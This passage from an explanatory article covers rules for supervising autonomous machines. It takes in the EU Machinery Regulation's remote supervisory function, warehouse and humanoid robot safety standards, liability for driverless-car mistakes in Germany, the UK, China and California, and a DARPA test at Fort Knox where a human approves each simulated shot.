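The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers mobile machines that work on their own, such as a driverless tractor or a robot that moves pallets. Where relevant, the maker has to build in a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely. The person may use it to control the machine only by starting it, stopping it or moving it to a safe position, and only while they can see the area, directly or on a screen.

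The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to run when the supervisory function is off. This is stricter in one respect than the rules for robotaxis, since a Waymo that loses its link may keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. The regulation puts this duty on the maker. It doesn't limit how many machines one warehouse employee may supervise or require anyone to count interventions.

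Safety standards for industrial mobile robots, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks in warehouses, focus on detecting people and stopping in time. If the robot does both reliably, nobody has to watch it. This approach works for a machine on four wheels, but a humanoid may fall on someone when its motors stop. The International Organization for Standardization has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Until companies have such a standard to build to, the simplest way to show that a humanoid is safe is to fence it off, but homes don't have room for fences.

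### Who pays for a mistake?

These legal systems generally do not make the remote worker pay for the damage. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable even without fault, up to 10 million euros for deaths and injuries in a crash, and must also insure the technical supervisor. In the UK, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The company that obtained the vehicle's authorisation is accountable to the regulator for how the vehicle drives.

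Chinese rules vary by city. Shenzhen holds the owner or manager of a car with no driver responsible, but they can then claim against the maker if the car was defective. In the EU, makers also face a new product liability directive that covers software, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026.

California has no special liability rule for remote assistance, so ordinary negligence and product liability law determines who pays. The DMV requires a company testing driverless cars to show that it can cover judgments of $5 million. Police can send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Under SB 1246, cities and counties will be able to sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. A court may have to decide whether a crash came from bad software or a remote agent's bad advice. It can do so only if the log includes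 the question sent to the agent, the picture on the agent's screen and the agent's answer, so record-keeping rules may matter as much as liability rules.

### A person to approve the shot

In mid-October 2026 DARPA tested four unmanned ground vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes how an operator received satellite images and a tip about a simulated enemy, then sent the vehicles to search the area. One scouted ahead while the other three waited. The others then moved up to cover it, and the group fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away. The last vehicle came over a ridge to inspect the result.

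Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said that all the movement and detection were autonomous, but that the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". Someone has to be answerable for the decision to use force, and a vehicle can't be. American military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a human doesn't necessarily have to approve each shot, so DARPA's choice was stricter than the policy requires.

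The account comes from the agency that developed the vehicles, and it doesn't include how often anyone had to help them move. Requiring a person to approve each shot is partly a matter of authority, but that person may also catch a false detection. The approval requirement would remain even if the software never made a mistake. As driving software improves, robotaxis should need help less often, but vehicles that get better at finding targets will give their operator more decisions to make.
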